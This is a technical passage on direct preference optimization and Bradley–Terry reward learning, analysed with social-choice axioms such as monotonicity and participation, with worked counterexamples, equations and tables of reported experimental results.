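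This tests monotonicity directly, because the model before DPO is also the model without the label. In larger experiments, which compare a model before and after training on thousands of labels, a response can lose probability because of other labels even if its own label helped it. The drop may even be correct. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises a response's probability when its true win rate exceeds the rate the current model implies, so a response that usually wins should still lose probability if the model implies that it wins even more often. A full test of the axiom would train the model twice, with and without one label, and compare the two finished models.

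In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on the base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and recorded the scores of the chosen and rejected responses just before and after each gradient step. The data came from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4, not a person, picked the better of two models' responses. Apart from a term that all responses to the prompt share, DPO's scores are log-ratios to the reference model, so a falling score means a falling probability. The chosen response's score rose at some steps and fell at others, and so did the rejected one's. The base models respected monotonicity more often than the instruction-tuned ones, but Bareilles and colleagues call this pattern far from robust.

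Later steps can undo the effect of one step, so these records don't show where the finished model ends up. Longer runs suggest that the falls in probability can last. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of Reddit post summaries for four epochs (passes through the data). Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds displacement on both training and test data.

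However, studies don't all measure the same fall. In *ACPO* (2026), which trains models that handle images and text, DPO first raises the chosen response's score, but the score then falls to about +2 while the rejected response's score drops to −25. At +2, the chosen response is still more likely than under the reference model, though less likely than at its peak.

### What can be monotone

Bareilles and colleagues distinguish several meanings of the claim that adding the label "$y$ over $z$" should help response $y$. Here $s_y$ is the score of $y$.

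| Kind of monotonicity | What it requires | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | $s_y-s_z$ does not fall | Locally, for DPO and other Bradley–Terry losses |
| Individual score | $s_y$ does not fall and $s_z$ does not rise | Under a demanding condition on overlap |
| Full pairwise | $s_y-s_w$ does not fall for any other response $w$ | When every response has its own free score |
| Individual probability | $\pi(y)$ does not fall and $\pi(z)$ does not rise | Wherever full pairwise monotonicity and its mirror image for $z$ hold |

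The last row follows from the policy formula, which one can rewrite as

$$\pi(y)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{w\neq y}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,e^{-(s_y-s_w)/\beta}}.$$

If $y$ gains on every other response, each term in the sum shrinks and $\pi(y)$ rises. Gaining on $z$ alone shrinks only one term.

Each kind of guarantee also comes in different strengths. A *global* guarantee covers any number of added labels, while a *local* one covers a label with a very small weight. A guarantee can apply to the minimum of the loss, where training would ideally end, or to the model after one gradient step.

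### Why the gap between the two responses grows

A model trained to the exact optimum always satisfies pairwise monotonicity, as the linear case showed. Training a neural network may reach only a local minimum, and Bareilles and colleagues prove a result for that case.

Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $\theta^*$ a strict local minimum of the loss on the existing labels. The slope of the loss is zero there, and its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian $K$, is positive definite, so a small move in any direction raises the loss. Now add "$y$ over $z$" with a small weight $\varepsilon$. The new label pushes the parameters in the direction that widens the gap between the two scores,

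$$g=\nabla s_y-\nabla s_z,$$

with the force $\alpha=1-\sigma(s_y-s_z)$ that any Bradley–Terry label exerts. The old labels resist through $K$. At the new minimum the two balance, so $K\,\Delta\theta\approx\varepsilon\alpha\,g$, and the parameters move by $\Delta\theta\approx\varepsilon\alpha K^{-1}g$. The gap between the scores changes by $g^\top\Delta\theta$:

$$\Delta(s_y-s_z)\approx\varepsilon\alpha\; g^\top K^{-1}g.$$

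The inverse of a positive definite matrix is also positive definite, so this quantity is positive whenever $g$ is not zero. The label then widens the gap between the two responses, however complicated the network is.

Bareilles and colleagues argue that a small weight is realistic, since one label is a tiny part of a large dataset. The assumption of a strict minimum is harder to defend, because a large model usually has far more parameters than labels, which leaves directions in which the loss stays flat. DPO's loss may also have no finite minimum. If the model can fit every label, the loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, and developers stop training after a few epochs.

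The theorem also needs a loss that always falls as the gap widens. IPO, a variant of DPO, instead pulls the gap toward a fixed target of 1. If $y$ already leads $z$ by more than that, another label "$y$ over $z$" narrows the gap, so even pairwise monotonicity can fail.

### Why both probabilities can fall

The gap between two scores can widen even as both scores fall. Suppose $y$ and $z$ each start with a probability of 30%, and all other responses share the remaining 40%. With $\beta=1$, the DPO loss on this label is 0.69. If $y$ rises to about 55% and $z$ drops to 5%, the loss falls to about 0.1. The loss also falls to about 0.1 if $y$ drops to 10% and $z$ to 1%, leaving 89% for the other responses, because $y$ is about ten times as likely as $z$ in both cases. Since the loss is about the same for both outcomes, the model's shared parameters determine which one training approaches.

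The same derivation gives the change in each score separately. Define $M_{uv}=\nabla s_u^\top K^{-1}\nabla s_v$, which generalizes the matrix of effects from the linear case. Then

$$\Delta s_y\approx\varepsilon\alpha\,(M_{yy}-M_{yz}),\qquad \Delta s_z\approx\varepsilon\alpha\,(M_{yz}-M_{zz}).$$

So $y$'s score falls if $M_{yz}$ exceeds $M_{yy}$.

As in the linear case, every possible pair is safe if each diagonal entry of $M$ is the largest in its row. Bareilles and colleagues call this *max-diagonal dominance* and think it highly unlikely in a language model, because $M$ has a row for every possible response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{50}$ responses of ten tokens alone, and the condition fails if even one response overlaps with $y$ more than $y$ does with itself. This argument is based on the size of $M$ rather than on measurement. Keeping the praised response's score from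 falling after a particular label only requires $M_{yy}\ge M_{yz}$ for that label's pair, and many labels may satisfy that.

For a single gradient step there is a simpler test, because the Hessian drops out. Let $g_y$ and $g_z$ be the gradients of $\log\pi(y)$ and $\log\pi(z)$. Yuan and colleagues show that a small DPO step on this label changes the log-probabilities by

$$\Delta\log\pi(y)\approx C\big(\|g_y\|^2-g_y\cdot g_z\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(z)\approx C\big(g_y\cdot g_z-\|g_z\|^2\big),$$

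where $C$ is positive. The praised response loses probability when the inner product $g_y\cdot g_z$ is larger than $\|g_y\|^2$, or equivalently when the cosine of the angle between the gradients exceeds $\|g_y\|/\|g_z\|$. If the rejected response's gradient is twice as long, a cosine above 0.5 is enough. Yuan and colleagues often observed longer gradients for rejected responses, which fits the common pattern of both probabilities falling. In the opposite case, when the chosen response has the longer gradient, both can rise.

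Shared wording is one source of large inner products. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short texts. When the answers were only "Positive" and "Negative", the correct answer gained probability. When both answers continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the correct answer lost probability, and it lost more when the shared ending was longer. The shared words have nearly the same gradient in both answers, but training pushes their probability up in the correct answer and down in the rejected one. A token's gradient is larger when the model gives the token a lower probability, so the downward push is larger if the ending is less probable after the rejected answer.

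This doesn't explain how "No" could lose to "Yes" in the single-token experiments. Yuan and colleagues prove that the preferred token gains in a one-token setting, but they assume that training changes only the model's last layer. Razin and colleagues let the model's internal state change too. This state is a vector $h$ that summarizes the text so far, and the model scores each possible next token $v$ by $W_v\cdot h$, where $W_v$ is a vector stored for that token. Training on the label "$y$ over $z$" moves $h$ in the direction $W_y-W_z$, which raises the score of every token whose vector has a positive dot product with $W_y-W_z$.

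Suppose, in a toy case, that each token's vector is a single number measuring how strongly it agrees, with −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". At $h=0$, each token has probability one third. Training on a label that prefers "No" to "Never" raises $h$, because −1 − (−2) = +1. At $h=1$, the probability of "No" has fallen to 11%, while "Never" has 4% and "Yes" has 84%. As in the linear counterexample, the label is evidence for less of something that the preferred response also has, which in this case is disagreement.

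For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. They summed the states along each response, took the inner product of the two sums, and subtracted the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. This score has the same form as $M_{yz}-M_{yy}$. They then ran DPO on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different similarity scores. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred responses lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred responses gained probability. The number of edits between the responses, which Pal and colleagues had proposed as the cause, did not predict the losses. So shared words can produce displacement in a controlled test but still predict it poorly in ordinary data.

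### Whether the labeler loses

A lower probability for $y$ does not necessarily hurt the labeler who preferred it. The labeler compared only two of a vast number of possible responses. If the lost probability goes to a response they would have liked even more, they are better off even though monotonicity has failed. Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse. They suspect that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, since DPO has improved models there.

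A response's total probability can also be a poor guide to what the model writes. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, tracked individual tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in a response had typically dropped by about 10, which divides its probability by some 22,000. One such token makes the exact response very unlikely, even if the model can still produce a close paraphrase.

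The clearest harm comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues generated pairs of responses to unsafe requests and trained two models to prefer refusals. An automatic judge supplied the labels. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a second model picked the better one. Although every label that compared a refusal with a harmful answer favored the refusal, refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

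Mathematics carries a similar risk. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that only a few responses to a math problem are correct, so probability lost by a correct response is likely to go to a wrong one. Several studies it cites found that DPO tends to lower performance on math and reasoning.

### When the policy cannot represent the preferences

DPO can also lower the probability of a favored response even when training finds the exact minimum on unlimited honest data. When the policy cannot represent every distribution, DPO is no longer equivalent to fitting a reward first. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then picks the closest reward that the policy can express, and that which reward is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

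Their example has three responses, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so people prefer $a_2$ to $a_1$ and $a_1$ to $a_3$. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can make $a_1$ more likely only by making $a_2$ less likely. All three start equally likely, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The next table works through the example for $\beta=1$.

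| Comparisons in the data | $\theta$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ (best) | $a_3$ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Almost all between $a_1$ and $a_3$ | near 1 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| Each pair equally often | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |

In the second row, truthful labels that $a_1$ beats $a_3$ lower the probability of the best response, $a_2$, from 33% to 9%. This differs from displacement because the preferred response in the labelled pair, $a_1$, does become more likely. The final model also reverses the preference between $a_1$ and $a_2$. If the model could score each response freely, the pair counts would not matter here, because the true rewards would fit every pair exactly. Gopalan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning on an accurate reward model would not lower the expected reward below its starting level. An example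 with three responses and one parameter is little evidence of how often this happens in a large model, but it rules out noise, scarce data and poor optimization as the cause.

Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable variable for each response in the data to absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. After AuxDPO training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training. The method needs two extra variables per label and adds another setting to tune.

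### Repairs to the loss and what they cost

The most direct way to fix displacement is to reward the preferred response's own probability. One version adds a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term that always pushes this probability up. DPOP, from Pal and colleagues, adds a penalty only when the probability falls below its level under the reference model. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, DPOP and other losses with such terms consistently raised the preferred responses' probabilities. But these terms depend on more than the gap between two scores, so the pairwise theorem does not cover some of the losses.

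Im and colleagues instead use N-DPO, which penalizes changes in the two responses' combined probability, adjusted for length. In the earlier example, where each response starts at 30%, holding the total at 60% rules out the outcome where they fall to 10% and 1%. If the total stays fixed and the gap widens, $y$ must gain probability. The penalty only discourages changes in the total, so it does not strictly guarantee that $y$ gains. The choice of repair made a substantial difference in their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback.

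| Training | Win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length | Average change on seven benchmarks | Pairs with the chosen response scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | | |
| DPO | 21.7% | −3.25 | 74.7% |
| DPO with SFT term | 4.1% | +0.53 | 37.7% |
| DPOP | 15.9% | +1.38 | 61.9% |
| N-DPO | 25.0% | +3.04 | 77.2% |

The SFT term and DPOP avoided DPO's losses on the benchmarks, which test knowledge and common sense, but they lowered the model's win rate and made its ranking of held-out pairs less accurate. With the SFT term, the model ranked most pairs in the wrong order. These drawbacks vary by model. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the SFT term gave the best benchmark results of any method and a win rate slightly above the untrained model's.

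Pipano and colleagues change the penalty for moving away from the reference model. They prove that DPO's loss is also the loss for a flawed problem, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the data. At the optimum of that problem, each of these responses has at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability if some response outside the data has at least as high a reward. The factor comes from the Kullback–Leibler penalty, which uses the function $t\ln t$, where $t$ is the ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability. This function has its minimum at $t=1/e$. Their replacement, SquaredPO, uses $\tfrac12(\ln t)^2$, which has its minimum at $t=1$. In effect, $\beta$ grows as a response loses probability, which strengthens the pull back toward the reference.

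Preferred summaries still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the preferred summaries whose probability fell in the first epoch under SquaredPO, only 4.21% kept losing probability in all of the next three. After four epochs, GPT-4 preferred the SquaredPO model's summaries to the original model's 51.0% of the time, while it preferred the DPO model's to the original's 34.7% of the time. DPO was slightly ahead after one epoch, but the difference was not significant. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition on the penalty is necessary for avoiding displacement, but they do not prove that it is sufficient.

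Developers can also change the data. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) combines comparisons with ratings of single responses, and proves for its scoring model that a higher rating never lowers the rated response's score. Ratings add information about individual responses that comparisons lack, but people have to provide those ratings. Razin and colleagues instead kept only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar by a length-adjusted version of their similarity score. This prevented the collapse in refusals and raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more, so this method required discarding at least 85% of the labels.

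## Participation: when answering leaves the labeler worse off than silence

A label can raise the preferred response, as monotonicity requires, and still leave the labeler worse off. Labelers compare two responses at a time, and their favorite may not be one of them. Raising the one they prefer of the two can then push their favorite down, in which case they would have been better off skipping the question.

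### Participation for a partial ballot and for a policy

The election version of participation assumes full rankings, which labelers don't submit. In the model that Hollender and Kraiczy use, each person $i$ ranks all possible responses, but the training procedure receives only a set $P_i$ of pairs, each reported in line with that ranking. They study unanimous preferences, not participation, but the model makes participation easy to state. Let $f$ be the response that ends up with the highest score. Participation then requires

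$$f(P_1,\dots,P_n)\;\succcurlyeq_i\; f(P_1,\dots,P_{i-1},P_{i+1},\dots,P_n)$$

for every labeler $i$, whatever the others report and whichever pairs $i$ happens to receive.

The preference $\succcurlyeq_i$ covers all responses, including those on which the labeler never reported. Definitions for elections can usually rely on the ballots alone. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023), for example, counts a no-show anomaly when removing some ballots that rank $X$ above $Y$ makes $X$ replace $Y$ among the winners, which anyone with the ballots can check. A labeler's report may not mention $X$ or $Y$, so the condition has to refer to what the labeler actually prefers. Two people can give the same label, with the same effect, and one gains while the other loses. A developer who has only the labels can't tell which one gained.

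For a trained policy, the natural measure is expected utility. If labeler $i$ gets utility $u_i(y)$ from response $y$, this is

$$U_i(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,u_i(y),$$

and participation requires that answering never lowers it. But a ranking doesn't determine utilities. Someone who ranks $A$ over $B$ over $C$ may find $B$ almost as good as $A$ or hardly better than $C$, and the same change in the policy can suit one of these people and not the other.

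For a given ranking, one lottery *stochastically dominates* another if, for each response $x$, it gives at least as high a chance of a response at least as good as $x$. Equivalently, it has at least as high an expected utility under every utility function that fits the ranking. Aziz (2016), in *Participation Incentives in Randomized Social Choice*, uses this relation to define three strengths of participation. The basic version requires only that silence never gives a strictly dominant lottery. *Strong* participation requires that the lottery from answering always weakly dominates the one from silence. *Very strong* participation also requires that the voter strictly gain whenever there was room for improvement.

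### A label that demotes the labeler's favorite

Noothigattu and colleagues, who proved that free Bradley–Terry scores are monotonic, describe this as "a kind of participation incentive". They write that if someone compares $a$ with $b$, the answer can only move the inferred utilities in the desired direction. This is correct for the two responses in the pair, but by their theorem the praised response also gains on every other response, and one of those may be the labeler's favorite.

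A small counterexample, calculated for this report, shows the consequence. Fourteen people have compared $A$ with $C$, and nine picked $A$. Eight have compared $B$ with $C$, and five picked $B$. Nobody has compared $A$ with $B$. A response compared with only one other gets the score that exactly reproduces its win rate, so with $C$ at zero, $A$ leads with a score of $\ln(9/5)=0.588$ to $B$'s $\ln(5/3)=0.511$.

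Now a labeler who ranks $A$ first, $B$ second and $C$ third receives the pair $B$ and $C$, and honestly picks $B$. $B$'s record against $C$ becomes 6–3, and its score rises to $\ln 2=0.693$, which is above $A$'s. The labeler's favorite has lost first place because of an honest label that worked as intended. The table compares this result with the labeler's two alternatives. The policies are calculated using a reference model that gives all three responses equal probability.

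| | Honest label, $B$ over $C$ | No label | False label, $C$ over $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of $A$ | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.588 |
| Score of $B$ | 0.693 | 0.511 | 0.223 |
| Highest score | $B$ | $A$ | $A$ |
| Policy at $\beta=1$ ($A$, $B$, $C$) | 37.5%, 41.7%, 20.8% | 40.3%, 37.3%, 22.4% | 44.4%, 30.9%, 24.7% |
| Policy at $\beta=0.1$ ($A$, $B$, $C$) | 25.8%, 74.1%, 0.1% | 68.2%, 31.6%, 0.2% | 97.2%, 2.5%, 0.3% |

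If only the top response matters, the labeler does better by staying silent or telling the lie than by answering honestly. The example also works with larger numbers. Without a penalty on the scores, the fit depends only on the proportions in the data, so if every count were 1,000 times larger, 1,000 labelers with this ranking would produce the same reversal.

*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* warns that people may want to withdraw truthful data after seeing that it made the model worse, and may start giving tactical answers instead. The paper raises this as a problem with models that are not monotone, but in the example the model is monotone and the labeler has the same reason to withdraw the label.

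### How much the second choice has to be worth

For a policy at $\beta=1$, the honest label lowers the probability of the labeler's favorite by 2.8 percentage points, but it also lowers the probability of their last choice by 1.6 points. Whether the labeler ends up better or worse off depends on how good they consider $B$.

Suppose the labeler's utility is 1 for $A$, 0 for $C$ and $v$ for $B$. The label changes only $B$'s score, so the probabilities of $A$ and $C$ stay in the ratio 1.8 to 1 and both fall as $B$'s rises. A draw from $A$ and $C$ in that ratio has expected utility $1.8/2.8=9/14$, or about 0.64, so the honest label hurts any labeler with $v$ below 9/14. Expected utility falls from 0.590 to 0.583 when $v=0.5$, and rises from 0.701 to 0.708 when $v=0.8$.

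The threshold depends on $\beta$, because the policy uses scores divided by $\beta$. The ratio of $A$ to $C$ becomes $1.8^{1/\beta}$, and the threshold is

$$v^*=\frac{1.8^{1/\beta}}{1.8^{1/\beta}+1}.$$

At $\beta=0.1$ this is about 0.997. Almost everyone with this ranking loses, and their losses are larger. For $v=0.8$, expected utility drops from 0.93 to 0.85. Such a policy already gives the last choice, $C$, almost no probability, so making it rarer helps little, while the shift in probability between $A$ and $B$ is large. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn more generally that strong optimization can turn seemingly minor errors in the reward into serious errors in the policy.

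Under Aziz's definitions, the example violates strong participation but not the basic version. The honest label lowers the chance of $A$ but raises the chance of $A$ or $B$, so neither policy dominates the other.

We can also compare the two policies without knowing $v$. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015), in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, describe a criterion that ranks one lottery above another if a draw from the first is more likely to be better than a draw from the second than to be worse. By this criterion, the honest label hurts the labeler at both values of $\beta$. At $\beta=1$ it hurts only slightly, as a response from the policy with the label is worse than one from the policy without it 33.0% of the time and better 31.7% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$ it is worse 51% of the time and better 8% of the time.

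### A label that hurts under every utility function

With four responses, a single honest label can violate even the basic version. This example is also a new calculation. A labeler ranks the responses $F, A, B, L$, from favorite to last choice. The existing data contain only three sets of comparisons: $F$ beat $B$ 90–10, $L$ beat $A$ 80–10, and $A$ and $B$ tied 1–1. The labeler is shown $A$ and $B$ and honestly picks $A$.

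| Response, in the labeler's order | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| $F$ | 47.4% | 32.1% |
| $A$ | 5.3% | 7.1% |
| $B$ | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| $L$ | 42.1% | 57.1% |

At $\beta=1$ with a uniform reference model, the label lowers the policy's chance of producing the labeler's favorite from 47% to 32%, one of their top two from 53% to 39%, and anything but their last choice from 58% to 43%. Silence therefore dominates answering, and the label hurts the labeler however much they value each of the four responses. The label also gives $L$ the highest score in place of $F$.

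This happens because the data tie $F$ closely to $B$ and $L$ closely to $A$, while the comparison between $A$ and $B$ is the only link between the two pairs. That comparison therefore determines how the responses in one pair rank against those in the other. One more win for $A$ doubles the odds of $A$ against $B$, and it also doubles the odds of $L$ against $F$. The monotonicity theorem still holds, since $A$'s score rises relative to $F$ and $B$ and does not change relative to $L$.

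With only three responses, silence cannot dominate a single honest label. If the labeler's favorite is in the pair, the label ranks it first, and its probability cannot fall. Otherwise, the label ranks the second choice above the last, and the last choice's probability cannot rise. Monotonicity therefore gives labelers a limited incentive to answer. It protects those who care only about their favorite when that response is in the pair, and those who care only about avoiding the worst response when that one is in the pair.

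### Answering every pair doesn't solve it

The labeler in the three-response example could have undone the harm by reporting more comparisons. If they had also reported $A$ over $C$, the record of $A$ against $C$ would have become 10–5, and $A$ and $B$ would have tied at $\ln 2$. A third report, $A$ over $B$, would have completed the ballot and put $A$ ahead. But a complete ballot can also backfire, as another new example shows.

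Response $A$ has beaten $D$ 9–2, and $B$ has beaten $D$ 400–100. Relative to $D$, the scores are $\ln 4.5=1.504$ for $A$ and $\ln 4=1.386$ for $B$, so $A$ leads. A new labeler ranks the responses $D, A, B$ from best to worst and honestly reports all three pairwise preferences.

At the best fit, the number of wins that each response has must equal the number that the scores imply. Write $A$, $B$ and $D$ for the scores. Response $A$ now has 10 wins from 12 comparisons with $D$ and one with $B$, while $B$ has 400 wins from 501 comparisons with $D$ and one with $A$:

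$$10=12\,\sigma(A-D)+\sigma(A-B),\qquad 400=501\,\sigma(B-D)+\sigma(B-A).$$

$B$, the labeler's last choice, must now lead. Suppose instead that $A$ were at least as high as $B$. Then $\sigma(A-B)$ would be at least ½, so the first equation would give $\sigma(A-D)\le 9.5/12=0.792$. In the second equation, $\sigma(B-A)$ would be at most ½, which gives $\sigma(B-D)\ge 399.5/501=0.797$. Together these bounds put $B$ above $A$, which contradicts the assumption. Solving the equations gives about 1.37 for $B$ and 1.34 for $A$.

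The labeler directly reported preferring $A$ to $B$, yet $A$ still lost its lead to $B$. This happened because $A$'s score rests on 11 comparisons and $B$'s on 500. One more loss to $D$ cuts $A$'s odds against $D$ from 4.5 to 3, but cuts $B$'s only from 4 to 3.96. The labeler meant to put $D$ above both, but reporting this lowers $A$'s score about forty times as much as $B$'s. The third report, $A$ over $B$, makes up only part of that difference.

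With a uniform reference model and $\beta=1$, the ballot raises the probability of $B$ from 42% to 45% and lowers that of $A$ from 47% to 44%. The probability of the labeler's favorite, $D$, rises slightly, from 10.5% to 11.4%. The ballot therefore hurts the labeler if the value they place on $A$ is more than about 0.24 of the way from their value for $B$ to their value for $D$. With $\beta=0.1$, the probability of $D$ is negligible with or without the ballot, and the ballot raises the probability of $B$ from 24% to 58%.

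This is statistically reasonable, since a score based on 11 comparisons should move more than one based on 500. The result looks perverse only if we treat the ballot as a vote, meant to move the outcome toward what the labeler prefers.

### Why the pool and the ballot can agree and still lose

In this example, the pool put $A$ above $B$ before the labeler arrived, and the labeler's ballot also puts $A$ above $B$, but combining them puts $B$ above $A$. An axiom called *separability* rules this out by requiring that if two datasets each lead to a higher score for $a$ than for $b$, the merged dataset does too.

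For complete ballots, separability would guarantee participation for the top response. Suppose $x$ wins without the labeler, and $y$ is some response they like less. The pool and the ballot both put $x$ above $y$, so the merged data must too, and $y$ can't win. Separability helps less with partial ballots. In the first example, the label "$B$ over $C$" on its own doesn't determine how $A$ ranks against $B$, so there was no agreement on that pair to preserve.

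Noothigattu and colleagues prove that separability fails for Bradley–Terry scores and for a large class of similar models. In their example, each of two datasets has $A$ beating $C$ by 6 to 4. The first also has $C$ beating $B$ by 100 to 1, and the second has $B$ beating $A$ by 100 to 1. In each dataset, the fit can follow the weak preference for $A$ over $C$ without fitting the other comparisons any worse, and the Bradley–Terry score of $A$ exceeds that of $C$ by 0.41. Together the datasets overwhelmingly favor $C$ over $B$ and $B$ over $A$, so the merged fit puts $C$ above $A$ by about 3.9, although $A$ won 12 of their 20 direct comparisons. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this behavior sensible, and it's hard to disagree in this case.

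A theorem about sports rankings suggests that the problem isn't limited to one model. In *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments*, Csató (2017) proves that even a weaker form of separability, which applies only when all players have played equally many matches in each of the two datasets, conflicts with *self-consistency*, the requirement that a player with the same results against stronger opponents must rank higher. His proof uses a season with four players. In the first half, players 1 and 3 each draw with players 2 and 4, so all four are level. In the second half, players 1 and 2 both lose to player 3 and draw with player 4, so 1 and 2 are level again. Over the whole season, players 1 and 2 each have three draws and a loss to player 3. But one of player 2's draws was against player 3, who is strong, while player 1 instead drew a second time with player 4. Self-consistency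 therefore ranks player 2 above player 1, even though they tied in both halves.

The Bradley–Terry fit chooses scores so that each response's actual wins match the wins the scores imply. If two responses have equally many wins, the one that faced harder opponents must therefore get the higher score. This makes the fit self-consistent, so it can't avoid reversals of this kind. A developer could avoid them by counting wins instead, but then a response could reach the top by facing weak alternatives. Csató compares the reversal to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in each part of the data disappears or reverses in the whole. He adds that the theorem means each method will sometimes give a troubling result, not that every method works badly all the time.

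Brandl and colleagues prove that any procedure that maximizes the sum of the participants' utilities satisfies participation. When a newcomer joins, the new result is at least as good as the old one for the whole group in total. It is no better in total for the earlier members, because they already had their best result, so the newcomer can't be worse off. Reward learning maximizes a sum of log-likelihoods instead, so the same argument guarantees only that adding a ballot produces scores that make the ballot's own answers at least as probable as before. In the example with $D$, the probability of the labeler's three answers taken together rises from 1.9% to 2.1%, but the response they like least gets the highest score.

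### When a complete ballot is safe

In both examples with three responses, one of the two leading responses had been compared with the common opponent more often than the other. If both are compared with it equally often, the risk from a complete ballot disappears.

Suppose $A$ and $B$ have each met every other response $z$ the same number of times, $n_z$. They may have met each other any number of times, $n_{AB}$. Let $W_A$ be the total wins of $A$. At the best fit,

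$$W_A=n_{AB}\,\sigma(r_A-r_B)+\sum_{z}n_z\,\sigma(r_A-r_z),$$

and the same equation holds for $B$ with $A$ and $B$ exchanged. If $r_A>r_B$, every term on the right is larger for $A$ than the matching term for $B$. So $A$ has the higher score exactly when it has more wins, no matter how unevenly people have compared the other responses with one another.

Now suppose a new labeler prefers $A$ to $B$ and answers every pair. Whenever they rank $B$ above some $z$, they also rank $A$ above $z$, so $A$ gains at least as many wins as $B$ against the other alternatives, plus one from the direct comparison. The exposures of $A$ and $B$ remain equal, so if $A$ led $B$ before, it still does.

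When every pair of responses has the same number of reports, this applies to all pairs. A response that the labeler likes less than the current winner then cannot overtake it, so the Borda count's participation guarantee also holds for the top Bradley–Terry score when ballots are complete and counts are equal.

Exactly equal counts also limit what one partial ballot can do. Say that every pair has the same number of reports, $A$ leads $B$ by at least one win, and a labeler adds only "$B$ over $C$". The new comparison adds one actual win for $B$ but also $\sigma(r_B-r_C)$ implied wins, so $B$ can pass $A$ only if

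$$W_B+1-\sigma(r_B-r_C)>W_A.$$

The left side is smaller than $W_B+1$, which is at most $W_A$, so this is impossible. A single label can break a tie but cannot overturn a lead. Several labelers who receive the same pair can overturn a lead, because their extra wins add up.

### Sampling designs that reduce the risk

The simplest way to get equal counts is to have each labeler rank the same short list of responses. A ranking of four responses contains six comparisons, one for each pair, so each added ranking keeps the counts equal. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often convert rankings of several responses into pairwise labels. This gives the safe case only where several people rank the same list. If every labeler gets a different list, the reward model combines different people's opinions only by generalizing from one list to another.

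A full round-robin among $N$ responses takes $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons, or 4,950 for 100 responses, while one round of random pairing takes 50. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) therefore uses the round-robin version of the Borda count only for settings with unrestricted resources.

A less demanding option is to equalize exposure only where the order matters. In *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons*, Csató (2016) studies groups of options that have all been compared with any given outside option the same number of times. For two ranking methods related to the Borda count, he proves that comparisons among the outside options can't affect the order within such a group. The argument about $A$ and $B$ gives the same result for a group of two under Bradley–Terry. A developer who knows the two leading responses could therefore ask each labeler who compares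 one of them with a third response, such as $C$, to compare the other with it as well. The developer would also need to fill the gaps in the existing data, which in the first example takes six more comparisons between $B$ and $C$. However, the leaders may change as labels come in.

Random sampling offers weaker protection. Halpern and colleagues show that the link to the Borda count still holds if both responses in each comparison come from the same distribution, even if some responses appear far more often than others. A response's frequency multiplies every term in its balance equation and cancels out, so the fitted order follows each response's average win rate against a randomly drawn opponent. But this holds in the limit of unlimited data. In a finite pool, rare responses have few comparisons, so a labeler who answers each pair once moves the scores of rare responses most, as in the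 example with $D$. The protection would remain only if each labeler's own comparisons followed the same frequencies as the pool.

### Where equal counts are not enough

The safe case concerns the response with the highest score, but a policy also gives probability to other responses. Suppose there are three responses with ten reports on each pair, where $B$ beat both $A$ and $C$ 9–1, and $A$ and $C$ split 5–5. At $\beta=1$ with a uniform reference, the policy gives $B$ 81.8% and the other two 9.1% each. A labeler who ranks $A, B, C$ now adds a complete honest ballot. The probability of $A$ rises to 13.8% and that of $B$ falls to 75.9%, but $C$ also rises, to 10.3%. The report that $A$ beats $B$ reduces $B$'s lead, and some of the probability that $B$ loses goes to $C$, the labeler's last choice. The ballot leaves the labeler worse off if they value $B$ at more than about 80% of the way from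 $C$ to $A$.

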